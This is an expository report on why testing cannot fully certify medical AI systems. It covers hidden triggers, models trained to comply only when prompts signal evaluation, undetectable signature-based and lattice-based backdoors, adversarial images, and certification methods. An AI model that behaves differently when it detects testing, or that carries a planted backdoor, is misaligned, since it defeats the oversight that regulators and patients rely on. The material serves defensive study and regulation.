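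(δL/4)(1 − ε)^T

for either the safe system or the faulty one. The last factor is the probability that all T tests miss the trigger, in which case both systems give the same results. Their real failure rates differ by at least δL, so a tester who picks the wrong system is off by at least half of that. With nothing to go on, the tester picks the wrong one half the time, and the two halves multiply to give the quarter in the formula.

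Take the chatbot from the previous section that fails only on a style of role-play found in one in 100,000 test prompts. Suppose the style is popular with attackers and makes up a tenth of real prompts. The chatbot always fails on it and never fails otherwise, so L is 1. After 1,000 tests the bound is

(0.1/4)(0.99999)^1000 ≈ 0.025.

Suppose two systems have real failure rates of 0 and 10%. For one of them, the tester's estimate is off by at least 2.5 percentage points on average. This lower bound falls to 0.9 points with 100,000 tests and to about 0.12 points with 300,000.

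As in the previous section, a limit on how far real use differs from the tests would help. If the style were at most ten times as common in real use as in the tests, the bound after 1,000 tests would be 0.0025 percentage points. A tester who suspects role-play in particular can also test more of it.

Srivastava therefore considers a second tester, who may choose any prompt in response to earlier answers. To make that freedom useless, he scatters the triggers with a hash function, a formula whose outputs look random, so that every new prompt has the same chance ε of containing one. The expected error is then at least

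(εL/4)(1 − Tε).

For the numbers above, the bound is about 0.00025 percentage points. It is this small because scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as in the tests. The triggers are therefore no cause for alarm unless someone knows where they are and sends them on purpose.

A tester with access to the system's internals might be able to find the triggers directly. Srivastava analyses a probe, a program that reads the model's internal state and flags inputs that set off the hidden behaviour. His formula for the number of samples should be used with caution because one correction in the proof doesn't hold in general. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, 10% of inputs contain the trigger, and the system fails on exactly those inputs. The corrected estimate of the failure rate on inputs with the trigger then averages about 56%, although the true rate is 100%. The method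 also requires inputs from real use, which a tester may not have before approval.

#### Systems that react to being tested

A hidden failure could appear only when the model is not being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies models whose behaviour depends on signs of evaluation. If a safe model and an unsafe one produce the same distribution of test results, no analysis of those results can tell them apart. This is true almost by definition, so the practical question is whether such models can exist. Santos-Grueiro built one by giving Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, simple additional training. It complied perfectly when prompts contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when prompts conveyed the same intent only implicitly.

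He trained the model to do this, so the experiment doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The theorem does not apply if the model cannot distinguish the tests from real use. Shadow deployment comes close to meeting that condition, because the chatbot receives real patients' messages. Adversarial tests are harder to disguise, because few ordinary patients send prompts that look like attacks.

### Weak points in accurate image classifiers

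A network that classifies new images accurately can also have a hidden weakness to small changes. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) prove this with a geometric construction in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*. In two dimensions, the malignant cases lie at the corners of a square drawn inside a circle, and the harmless cases lie elsewhere on the circle, well away from the corners. A network that answers "malignant" inside the square or on its edge, and "harmless" outside it, classifies every case correctly. But because each malignant case lies exactly on a corner, three-quarters of small random changes move it outside the square, where the network calls it harmless. In 20 dimensions, all but about one in a million do.

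A second network, which uses a slightly larger square, is also right in every case, and small changes to the input don't alter its answers. The two networks' parameters can be arbitrarily close, so neither the test accuracy nor a glance at the parameters would show which network is fragile. With 1,000 cases, half of them malignant on average, the theorem implies a probability above 99% that the first network is unstable on at least 450 of them.

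A tester could discover this weakness immediately by adding a little random noise to the images. Bastounis and colleagues therefore modify the data so that a few malignant cases lie on the corners of the larger square, where the second network is also fragile. In 20 dimensions with two such corners, a new case falls on one of them about once in a million times. A set of 1,000 cases would therefore have a 99.9% chance of containing none of them, in which case the second network would pass every noise test. Showing that such cases are rare takes far less data than ruling them out, which Bastounis and colleagues conclude requires a data set that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

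To rule out a hidden failure near a tested image, the tester needs to know how fast the network's score can change as the image changes, and how far the score is from the point where the label changes. If that distance is large compared with the fastest possible change in the score, no small alteration to the image can change the label. A smooth network, whose score changes only slowly, is not enough by itself, because a developer can make any network smoother by dividing all its scores by 1,000 without changing any labels.

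#### Why random noise misses the attack

Noise exposes the first network because its malignant cases lie exactly on the boundary between the two answers. If there is even a small gap, noise becomes a poor test. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an image at distance a from a flat boundary in d dimensions. The tester makes random changes of size up to b, where b is at least a. Each one crosses the boundary with probability at most

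½(1 − a²/b²)^(d/2).

As the first section explained, only a small part of a random change points in the harmful direction. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Even if random noise can be five times the size of the smallest successful attack, the formula puts the chance that it causes a failure at about 3 in 10^28.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Sutton and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained classifiers to tell apart pairs of categories, such as aeroplanes and cats, in a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. The typical classifier was right on about 96% of test images, and an attack could change its answer on about 90%. For each vulnerable image, they tried 2,000 random changes at each of several maximum sizes and recorded whether any changed the answer.

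| Image classifier | Maximum size of noise, relative to the smallest successful attack | Vulnerable images exposed by 2,000 random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of categories, 32 by 32 pixels | 2 times | 0.17% |
| Pairs of categories, 32 by 32 pixels | 5 times | 2.6% |
| Pairs of categories, 32 by 32 pixels | 10 times | 41% |
| ResNet50, 1,000 categories, 224 by 224 pixels | 10 times | 2.5% |

Noise exposed far more of the vulnerable images than the formula for a flat boundary predicts, but it still missed most of them. It did worse on the larger images, where the attack worked on 94% and noise ten times as large as the attack exposed only 2.5% of those. Sutton (2024), in *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, sums this up as "Probabilistic stability does not prevent deterministic instability", meaning that an image can withstand nearly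 all random changes and still have a small change that fools the classifier every time.

This evidence is more relevant to medical classifiers than the constructions above, because Sutton and colleagues trained or downloaded ordinary networks rather than designing them to fail. But it shows only that random noise is a weak test. A tester with access to the classifier's internals can calculate which direction raises its error fastest, and for a flat boundary this is the direction of the shortest attack. Sutton and colleagues also prove, in their simplified model, that a change which pushes one image well past the boundary will probably work on others of the same class. Attackers and testers could both reuse such a change.

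### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Failures are hardest to detect when someone has hidden them on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest company hired to train a classifier could plant a backdoor that lets it change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

Their first method uses digital signatures, a standard tool for proving who sent a message. The sender signs the message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. In a skin classifier, for example, the check could read a message and a signature from the faintest details of each pixel's brightness. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company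 wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. The company can then sell fraudulent dermatologists photographs altered to contain a valid signature.

A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This is infeasible if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on that assumption, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, running any practical number of tests does not help, however cleverly they are chosen. Even a regulator who obtained one doctored photograph could not make a second. The twelve-character string in the first section is a weaker backdoor because anyone who sees it once can reuse it.

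Srivastava describes a related scheme in which the triggers are created while the system is in use. Each input has two parts, and the system misbehaves if applying a certain one-way function to the second part gives the first. Someone with a secret shortcut for reversing the function can produce a matching second part for any first part. The scheme fails if the tester can compute the function, for example by copying it from the software, because the tester can then create a trigger by choosing a second part and calculating the first from it.

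#### What if the tester can see inside?

A signature check might be visible to someone who examines the network. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second method that hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the complete network and its training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, assuming that certain lattice problems, which concern grids of points, are hard to solve. Newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the same kind of assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for a simple type of network with one hidden layer. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the repeated adjustments used to train most modern networks, including those in medical imaging.

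Suppose an honest company trains a classifier with no adversarial inputs, and a dishonest one produces a copy that looks the same but has an adversarial input close to every ordinary one. An efficient checker that never approves a vulnerable classifier must reject the copy. Since it can't tell the two apart, it must almost always reject the honest classifier too. A valid proof about a particular network still holds, but some safe networks have no proof that an efficient checker can find.

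The client can protect itself without detecting the backdoor. It can require proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers from a trustworthy source. That works if the company only supplies computing power, but it is much harder if the client also relies on the company's expertise to design the training. The client can also run the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers, which cancels the effect of small changes to the input. The noise has to be considerably larger than the attacker's change, but too much noise makes the classifier inaccurate. Training the network a little further may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that a company can build a network that such training leaves unchanged.

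All of these backdoors require a dishonest supplier or an intruder in the training process. A hospital that trains its own classifier on its own computers is at less risk than a manufacturer that builds a chatbot on another company's model.

### Do the theorems apply to real medical systems?

These theorems show that every black-box testing method will fail on some system in a broad class. They don't establish that a particular medical system hides a failure, or how likely that is. Srivastava acknowledges that his bounds come from worst-case models and don't imply that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers. Santos-Grueiro says that tests remain useful for finding failures and measuring behaviour under stated conditions.

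The failures of current systems are usually easy to find. Pan and colleagues, for example, needed to search far fewer than a trillion inputs to break most of the correct exam answers. But as developers fix the failures that tests reveal, more of the remaining ones are failures the tests miss. The theorems are therefore most relevant to a system that has passed every test.

A tester with access to a model's internals may be able to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by counting failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives one in 10^10 and one in 10^20 as examples of probabilities that a tester cannot tell apart by counting.

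In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) break the rare event into a series of less rare ones. They generate many possible internal states and score how close each is to producing the unwanted output. They discard the states that score below a threshold, generate new ones similar to those that remain, and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the states pass each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million. They used this method to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

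Their models were very small, with one, two or four layers, and the unwanted output was a single word or fragment of a word. The estimates also depend on a simplified statistical description of the model's internal states, and will be wrong if that description is wrong. Parulekar and Liu found that an older method tends to overestimate rare probabilities, which may be the safer mistake for a triage chatbot. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for larger, modern models. The method tracks the model's internal state as it writes and concentrates on partly written answers that seem likely to turn harmful. The paper reports that this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

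Both methods estimate how often a failure happens under stated conditions, so neither can prove that it never happens. They also need some internal sign that the model is getting closer to a failure. A signature backdoor would probably give no such sign, because an almost valid signature has no more effect than a random one.

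## What can be guaranteed when changes to the input are small?

For a single image, a tester can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer, whatever the method of attack. Formal verification does this by analysing the network mathematically. Randomized smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the image, takes the most common answer, and uses the vote to calculate how large a change the guarantee covers. With either method, the changes covered are usually very small, and the proof doesn't show that the original answer was correct.

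### Formal verification

A verification program takes a network, an image x and a limit r, and tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. In the simplest method, interval bound propagation, the program replaces each pixel with a range. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 and may change by 0.01, its range is 0.49 to 0.51. The program then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit could produce. If the lowest possible score for "harmless" is above the highest possible score for "malignant", no permitted change can switch the label.

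This method often fails to find a proof that exists, because it treats values as independent when they are not. Suppose two units always produce the same number, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the program calculates a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, the ranges can widen until those for the two labels overlap.

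In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) call such a method incomplete because it can fail to find a proof even when no adversarial input exists. A complete method finds either a proof or an adversarial input if it has enough time. It might split the problem into two cases, one with a certain unit switched on and one with it off, and calculate tighter ranges for each. Every split can double the number of cases, so splitting on 50 units can produce more than 10^15. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth on every network.

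*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest between verification programs. One set of problems used two vision transformers, a type of network common in recent image software. The set's designers had shrunk them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), whereas ordinary versions have millions. These networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The programs had 100 seconds per image to check changes of one brightness level per pixel. Two other sets used networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters on images of at most 56 by 56 pixels. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed changes to only a single pixel.

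Verification programs can also contain mistakes. In the contest, a program lost 150 points for a wrong answer and earned 10 for a correct one. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes faults that caused existing software to approve outputs that were not robust.

A developer can make the proof easier by limiting how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the score for "harmless" is 0.6 higher than the score for "malignant", and that gap can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input, no change smaller than 0.3 units can switch the label. Cullen and colleagues note that this approach can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing, but it works with fewer types of network and often guarantees the label only against smaller changes. The developer also has to build in the limit during training, so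 a regulator cannot simply apply the method to a finished product.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only the labels that a classifier gives, so it works with almost any network. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Make n copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, the copies look very grainy.
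2. Classify every copy and find the most common label, A.
3. Count the copies with label A, and calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. This is the Clopper-Pearson method from the section on clean results, used here to find the lowest plausible rate instead of the highest.
4. If p is one half or less, decline to answer. Otherwise, return the label A and the radius

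R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

A share p of the bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the average. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2 for p = 0.977. Testers often choose the label with a small, separate set of copies so that the choice does not bias the count. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 100 copies for the choice and 10,000 for the count.

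The radius is a distance in the ordinary geometric sense, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. If an altered image is close to the original compared with σ, its noisy copies look much like the original's, so the vote cannot change much. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is flat and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. After a move of length r, the share of copies with label A is still at least

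Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a share. This share stays above one half as long as r is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, if p is 0.977 and σ is 0.25, the radius is about 0.5. An attacker who moves the image by 0.25 can reduce the share to 84% at most, and A still wins the vote.

The previous section described images that keep their label under nearly all random noise but change label after a small deliberate alteration. Smoothing doesn't repair the network, so an altered image submitted directly may still fool it, but most noisy copies of that image will not. The guarantee therefore applies only if the manufacturer sells the voting system as its product and the system runs the vote for every patient.

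### How the test budget limits the radius

Let α be the allowed error, meaning the highest acceptable chance that p is above the true probability. If all n copies get the same label, the lower confidence bound is

p = α^(1/n).

Even a perfect vote therefore produces a limited radius. The table uses σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound p | Radius R |
|---|---|---|
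| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 1.09 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the largest radius that can be certified than the one before. Certifying a radius of 1.25, about twice the maximum for 1,000 copies, would take about 24 million copies.

More copies help even less when the vote is not unanimous. If 90% of copies get the winning label, an approximation from Seferis and colleagues gives a radius of about 0.28 with 1,000 copies and 0.32 with 100,000. They find that using a tenth or a hundredth of the usual number of copies commonly reduces the radius by about 20%, so using fewer copies may be sensible.

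Doubling the noise level σ also doubles the radius if the vote stays the same, but heavy noise can hide the details that distinguish a melanoma from a harmless mole. Developers therefore usually train the classifier on noisy images first.

*RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 standard photographs, with up to 100,000 copies each, takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. At about 108 seconds per image, a clinic with 200 images a day would need six hours of processing daily. The paper proposes training a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then correcting its predictions using a set of calibration images. Such corrections normally assume that new images resemble the calibration images, which may not be true of an attacker's images.

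### What does a radius mean on a medical image?

If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.95 evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel greyscale image, each pixel changes by 0.95/224, or about 0.4% of the brightness range (roughly one level out of 256). In Gabriel and Yusuf's chest X-ray experiment, each pixel could change by 2.1%. On an image of the same size, that allows a change of length up to 4.7, about five times the radius that 100,000 unanimous copies can guarantee. Cullen and colleagues also say that current guarantees are often too small to rule out changes that people cannot see.

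Some harmless changes are much larger than the radius. Making the whole image 5% brighter moves it a distance of about 11, although a radiologist would read it the same way. Other changes fit within the radius but matter clinically. Tiny bright specks of calcium on a mammogram can be a sign of breast cancer. If a speck covers three pixels and is brighter than its surroundings by half the brightness range, adding it moves the image a distance of about 0.87. A radius of 0.95 would then guarantee that the classifier gives the same answer with or without the speck, which would be a fault if the speck should change the diagnosis. The radius therefore has no fixed clinical meaning, and a manufacturer would have to work out for each task which changes should not affect the answer.

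Researchers have tested these methods mostly on everyday photographs. They usually measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Earlier medical work applied smoothing to software that outlines structures in scans and to models that combine images with text. The most recent medical example, *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026), does not report certified accuracy but concerns calibration, which is whether a classifier is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

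Fillioux and colleagues group a classifier's predictions by confidence and calculate an upper limit for each group on the gap between confidence and accuracy under attack. The limit is the sum of the gap on unaltered images, an allowance for sampling error, and the largest expected change in confidence within a radius of 0.1. Even on an image of only 28 by 28 pixels, an attacker who spreads the change evenly within that radius can alter each pixel by less than one brightness level.

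The limits were tested on 11 sets of medical images, including blood cells, skin lesions and pneumonia X-rays. On eight of the sets, the limit for ResNet18, a widely used network, held in 95% of confidence groups under projected gradient descent attacks. On the other three, where the training and test images differed, it held in 23%. On the first eight, the limit differed from the actual gap by an average of 0.49, where the largest possible gap is 1.

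The method failed in 5% of the groups because of the attack itself, so it does not provide a true guarantee. It estimates the change in confidence from the slope at the original image, but the slope can be steeper nearby. It also has no term for cases where the attack changes the predicted label. Fillioux and colleagues call the work exploratory, and it doesn't yet support a certificate for a medical product.

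*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) measures how often classifiers fail under realistic corruptions of medical images, and presents this as more practical than studying the worst possible change. This is a reasonable way to prepare for a blurry scanner. But the failure rate applies to a stated distribution of corruptions, so it may not hold for changes that the fraudulent dermatologist chooses deliberately.

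### From one image to a whole distribution

A regulator needs to know about future patients' images as well as the ones in the test. Suppose a tester draws 500 images at random, and a smoothed classifier labels every one correctly with a radius of at least 0.5. By the reasoning for clean results, the tester can be 95% confident that the classifier would get at most 0.60% of images from that distribution wrong, either as they are or after some change of up to 0.5. With an allowed error of 0.001, smoothing misses at most one failure in a thousand, which barely changes the bound.

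No classifier can have such a radius around every possible image unless it always gives the same answer. If it uses two labels, there is a boundary between them, and a tiny alteration can change the label of an image right next to that boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, take certified robustness to mean a guarantee around every input and conclude that efforts to achieve it are futile. They are right under that definition, but a classifier can decline to answer near the boundary, and a certificate can allow a small share of exceptions.

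Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, do the latter. For an image x, let rob(x) be the distance to the nearest image with a different label, and conf(x) the classifier's confidence in its answer. They call a classifier approximately globally robust if

Pr[rob(X) < ρ | conf(X) ≥ κ] < ε, for X drawn from D.

Among images that the classifier labels with confidence κ or more, the fraction whose label can be changed by an alteration smaller than ρ is less than ε.

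The tester draws s images at random and uses another method, such as an attack or a verification program, to measure rob(x) for each. This turns each image into a pair of numbers, its robustness and its confidence. The tester then looks for a combination of ρ and κ that no image in the sample violates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee holds for all such combinations at once, with a limit of ε/p_min instead of ε. Here p_min is the smallest share of images that must reach the confidence level κ for the guarantee to cover it. The sample is large enough if

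s ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) × [ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))].

Because s appears on both sides, a computer has to find the smallest value that works. The number of pixels and the size of the network do not appear, since the method uses only two numbers per image, but a larger network still takes longer to check.

With ε = 0.0001 and both δ and p_min at 0.01, the tester needs 989,534 images to obtain a limit of 1%. Many of these images are needed to cover every combination of ρ and κ. If the tester chose one combination in advance, 459 images classified with sufficient confidence and without a violation would establish the same 1% limit with 99% confidence. Even if only one image in 100 met that confidence threshold, the tester would need to collect about 46,000 images.

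#### What the experiments found

Blohm and colleagues tried the method on 40 networks that recognise handwritten digits or objects in small photographs. The largest had about 9.5 million parameters. They ran the method 230 times, using 989,534 images when they measured robustness with an attack and 31,635 when they used a verification program. They then checked the results on 10,000 new images. In 211 runs the new images were consistent with the guarantee, and in the other 19 the violations were mostly slight.

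They suspect that imperfect sampling caused many of the violations. They did not have a million independent photographs, so they added random noise to the images they had set aside. For the object photographs, about 10,000 originals produced 989,534 images, or about 99 each. As with prompts written from one template, the effective sample size could be much smaller than the total. Few hospitals have a million independent images of one condition, so most would face the same difficulty.

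#### What remains without a guarantee

If the tester measures robustness with an attack, a smaller change than the one the attack found may also change the label. The result then shows resistance only to that attack, not to every change of size ρ. A verification program avoids this problem but takes longer. For one network with 1.7 million parameters, a run on 31,635 images took about four hours.

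The guarantee also does not cover images that the classifier labels with little confidence. These often include the borderline cases where doctors would most want its help.

It is also very sensitive to changes in the patient population. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the test distribution and the real one give to any set of images. The limit then rises from ε/p_min to

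(ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ).

With the values above, a Λ of only 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to about 12%. A Λ of 0.005 raises it above 100%, which makes it meaningless. A new hospital could easily differ from the old one by more than 0.005.

### Does certified robustness make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main objection is that an altered image can also get a certificate, because a certificate can cover a wrong label. If the dermatologist changes a photograph enough to move it well past the boundary, the insurer's software might report "malignant" with a large radius. The insurer could mistake this for evidence that the image was unaltered.

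They also warn that an attacker who can see the radius learns how much to change the image, and they recommend showing the radius only to trusted users. More broadly, they worry that buyers will hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other protections.

Two years earlier, Mangal and colleagues had addressed many of the same issues in a defence of certificates. They argue that without a proof, each new defence lasts only until someone finds a better attack, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. A proof ends this cycle for changes of the stated size. They accept that real attackers aren't limited to small changes, but consider resistance to small changes a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. The distance between two images is also easy to calculate, whereas nobody has a formula for whether they mean the same thing.

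Mangal and colleagues also describe a classifier that checks its own robustness on each new image and returns no label if the check fails. This partly answers the objection about altered images. Suppose the insurer knew that the dermatologist could change a photograph by at most 0.5. If the classifier labeled the submitted photograph "malignant" with a radius of 0.6, the original would lie within that radius, so the alteration could not have changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee works against an attacker whose changes stay within the radius. But the insurer never sees the original photograph and cannot enforce a limit of 0.5.

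The two papers therefore differ less on the mathematics than on whether a partial guarantee helps or misleads its users. Either way, a regulator can learn from a failed check that an invisible alteration changes the classifier's answer, though a pass rules out this weakness only for the images tested. Mangal and colleagues hope for better results because they see no theoretical conflict between accuracy, robustness and efficient proofs. They assume that images with different correct labels are clearly separated, which seems realistic for pandas and gibbons but less so for moles on which specialists disagree.

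### Cropped images, swapped images and rewritten text

A certificate may not cover even simple edits to an image. If the left half of a 224 by 224 pixel image is black and the right half is white, shifting it sideways by one pixel switches 224 pixels between black and white. The two images look the same, but the distance between them is about 15, almost 16 times the radius of 0.95. Cropping a photograph of a mole and enlarging the rest moves almost every detail to a different pixel. Researchers have extended smoothing to some geometric changes, but the tester has to specify those changes in advance.

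Swapping images defeats the guarantee in another way. If the dermatologist submits an image of somebody else's melanoma, the classifier can correctly label the image "malignant" with a large radius, even though the answer is wrong for his patient. The same happens if he puts his patient's name on an existing melanoma image without changing any pixels.

For the triage chatbot, it is unclear what counts as a small change. A tester can make a pixel slightly brighter but has no comparable way to make the word "chest" slightly different. Counting altered words does not solve the problem, as the first section noted, and a patient can rewrite a whole message about chest tightness without changing the facts.

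## What can be certified when the attack or the source of prompts is specified?

If a tester specifies how an attack works or where the prompts come from, a limited number of trials can establish an upper bound on how often the system fails. For example, a thousand labelled images can show that a particular attack fools a classifier on at most 10% of images. Some of these methods also work for text. None of the bounds apply if an attacker uses a different attack or writes a different kind of prompt.

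### Certifying a classifier against a named attack

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024; presented at the AAAI conference in 2025) describes a test for image classifiers. An attack such as projected gradient descent has settings, including the number of rounds and the size of each step. The attacker chooses these, so testing only one combination could make a classifier look safer than it is. The test is meant to give a ceiling that holds for every combination on a list.

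The tester first fixes the attack, the largest change it may make and the way of measuring that change. If λ stands for one combination of settings and A_λ(X) for the image that the attack produces from X, the adversarial risk is

R(λ) = Pr[the classifier labels X correctly and A_λ(X) incorrectly], for X drawn from D.

The worst-case risk, R*, is the largest R(λ) on the list. A classifier is (α, ζ)-safe if the tester has certified it with a procedure that satisfies

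Pr[the procedure declares that R* ≤ α] ≤ ζ whenever R* > α.

Feng and colleagues set α to 0.10 and ζ to 0.05, so a classifier that the attack fools on more than 10% of images has at most a 5% chance of passing. Despite its name, the definition describes the test more than the classifier, because ζ limits the chance of false certification. As with a clean result, ζ is not the chance that a classifier that has passed is unsafe.

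The settings exclude the size of the change, because no ceiling would be possible if the attacker could alter images without limit.

The definition also ignores images the classifier already gets wrong. A classifier that always answers "malignant" therefore has an adversarial risk of zero, because no attack can change its answer. A regulator would need to add the ordinary error rate. If a skin classifier mislabels 12% of unaltered photographs and the attack causes errors on another 10%, the dermatologist can get a wrong answer on 22%.

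#### The hypothesis test

The tester needs a calibration set, which here means n labelled images drawn independently from the intended population and kept out of training. For each λ, the tester attacks every image and records the share R̂(λ) on which the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one. If this share is above α, the classifier fails. Otherwise the tester calculates a p-value, which limits how likely such a good result would be if the true risk were above α:

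p(λ) = min{exp(−n h(R̂(λ), α)), e × Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ nR̂(λ)]},

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), and Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n independent attempts that each succeed with probability α. The classifier passes if the largest p-value on the list is at most ζ.

With 1,000 images and the values above, a classifier passes if the attack fools it on at most 80 images under the worst settings. A classifier with a true risk of 9% meets the 10% limit but would fail this test about 85% of the time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits the chance of passing an unsafe classifier but not the chance of failing a safe one.

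Adding more settings to the list does not make false certification more likely. If a classifier is unsafe, at least one combination has a risk above α, and the classifier can pass only if that combination's p-value is low by chance. The tester had to divide the allowed error among the separate bounds for ten medical harms, but does not have to here because the only result is a pass or a fail against a limit fixed in advance.

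#### Searching the attack's settings

Computing each p-value requires attacking every image in the calibration set, so 100 combinations and 1,000 images mean 100,000 attacks. To save time, Feng and colleagues use a search method called Bayesian optimisation. After each trial, a program estimates the p-value of every combination and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tries the combination for which the estimate plus a multiple of its uncertainty is highest. The search therefore favours combinations that look dangerous or whose p-values are still uncertain.

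The program reports the average p-value from its trials. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the guarantee requires a pass mark stricter than ζ. The theorem shows that this adjustment shrinks as the search continues, but omits the constants a regulator would need to calculate it.

In a trial with one network, one attack and 100 combinations, the search eventually gave a higher, more cautious p-value than trying all 100 did. This is encouraging, but it is only one trial. A tester with a short list can avoid the problem by trying every combination.

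#### Vision transformers and ResNets

Feng and colleagues tested nine networks on 1,000 everyday photographs. Three were ResNets, which process an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and three were vision transformers, which compare distant parts of an image directly. The other three, two ResNets and a vision transformer, had undergone adversarial training, meaning they were trained on attacked images. The attacks included two white-box and two black-box methods.

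The vision transformers generally did better than the ResNets, and larger networks did better than smaller ones of the same type. Feng and colleagues suggest that comparing distant parts of an image may help a transformer resist changes that exploit local details, but they did not test this explanation. White-box attacks did more damage than black-box ones, even with smaller changes.

Adversarial training improved the results but made the networks less accurate on ordinary photographs. Some of the improvement may come from the definition of risk, since a photograph that a network already misclassifies does not add to its risk. The comparisons also use p-values, which do not directly show how much more often an attack succeeds on one network than on another.

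#### What the certificate covers

A PROSAC certificate covers only the named attack, for the stated size and measure of change and the listed settings. If the certificate is for projected gradient descent, it does not cover the dermatologist rotating the photograph or using an attack published after approval. The certificate is still more informative than a result for one version of an attack. In Gabriel and Yusuf's chest X-ray study, for example, a list of settings that included 20 or more steps would probably have caught some of the failures the one-step attack missed.

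The test also doesn't need clinicians to judge the answers. It mainly requires computing time and a calibration set that represents the intended patients. Feng and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could use their method to comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Act does not specify which attacks to include.

### A failure rate chosen by regulators

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority choose the acceptable failure probability before anyone tests the system. The authority would also define the operating domain, the range of input variation the system must handle. They compare the acceptable failure probability to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society tolerates in return for mobility. They mention acute clinical triage as a field with no agreed failure rate and no accident record from which to derive one.

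The developer then has to show that the system meets the limit. For an image classifier, Levy and Perl recommend an existing method called RoMA, which has four steps:

1. Make many random changes to an image, all within the allowed size.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula and check again.
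4. Use the average and spread of the curve to calculate the probability that a wrong label's score exceeds a set threshold.

An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images in one category and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

The certificate concerns only random changes, which often miss the weaknesses that an attack would find. Levy and Perl state that it does not measure resistance to malicious attacks.

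#### Extrapolating from a bell curve

RoMA's fourth step lets a small sample support a claim about very rare failures. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies of a mole photograph produce wrong-label scores with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score above 0.50 counts as a failure. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the bell curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion. Showing this without the curve would take about three billion copies with no failures.

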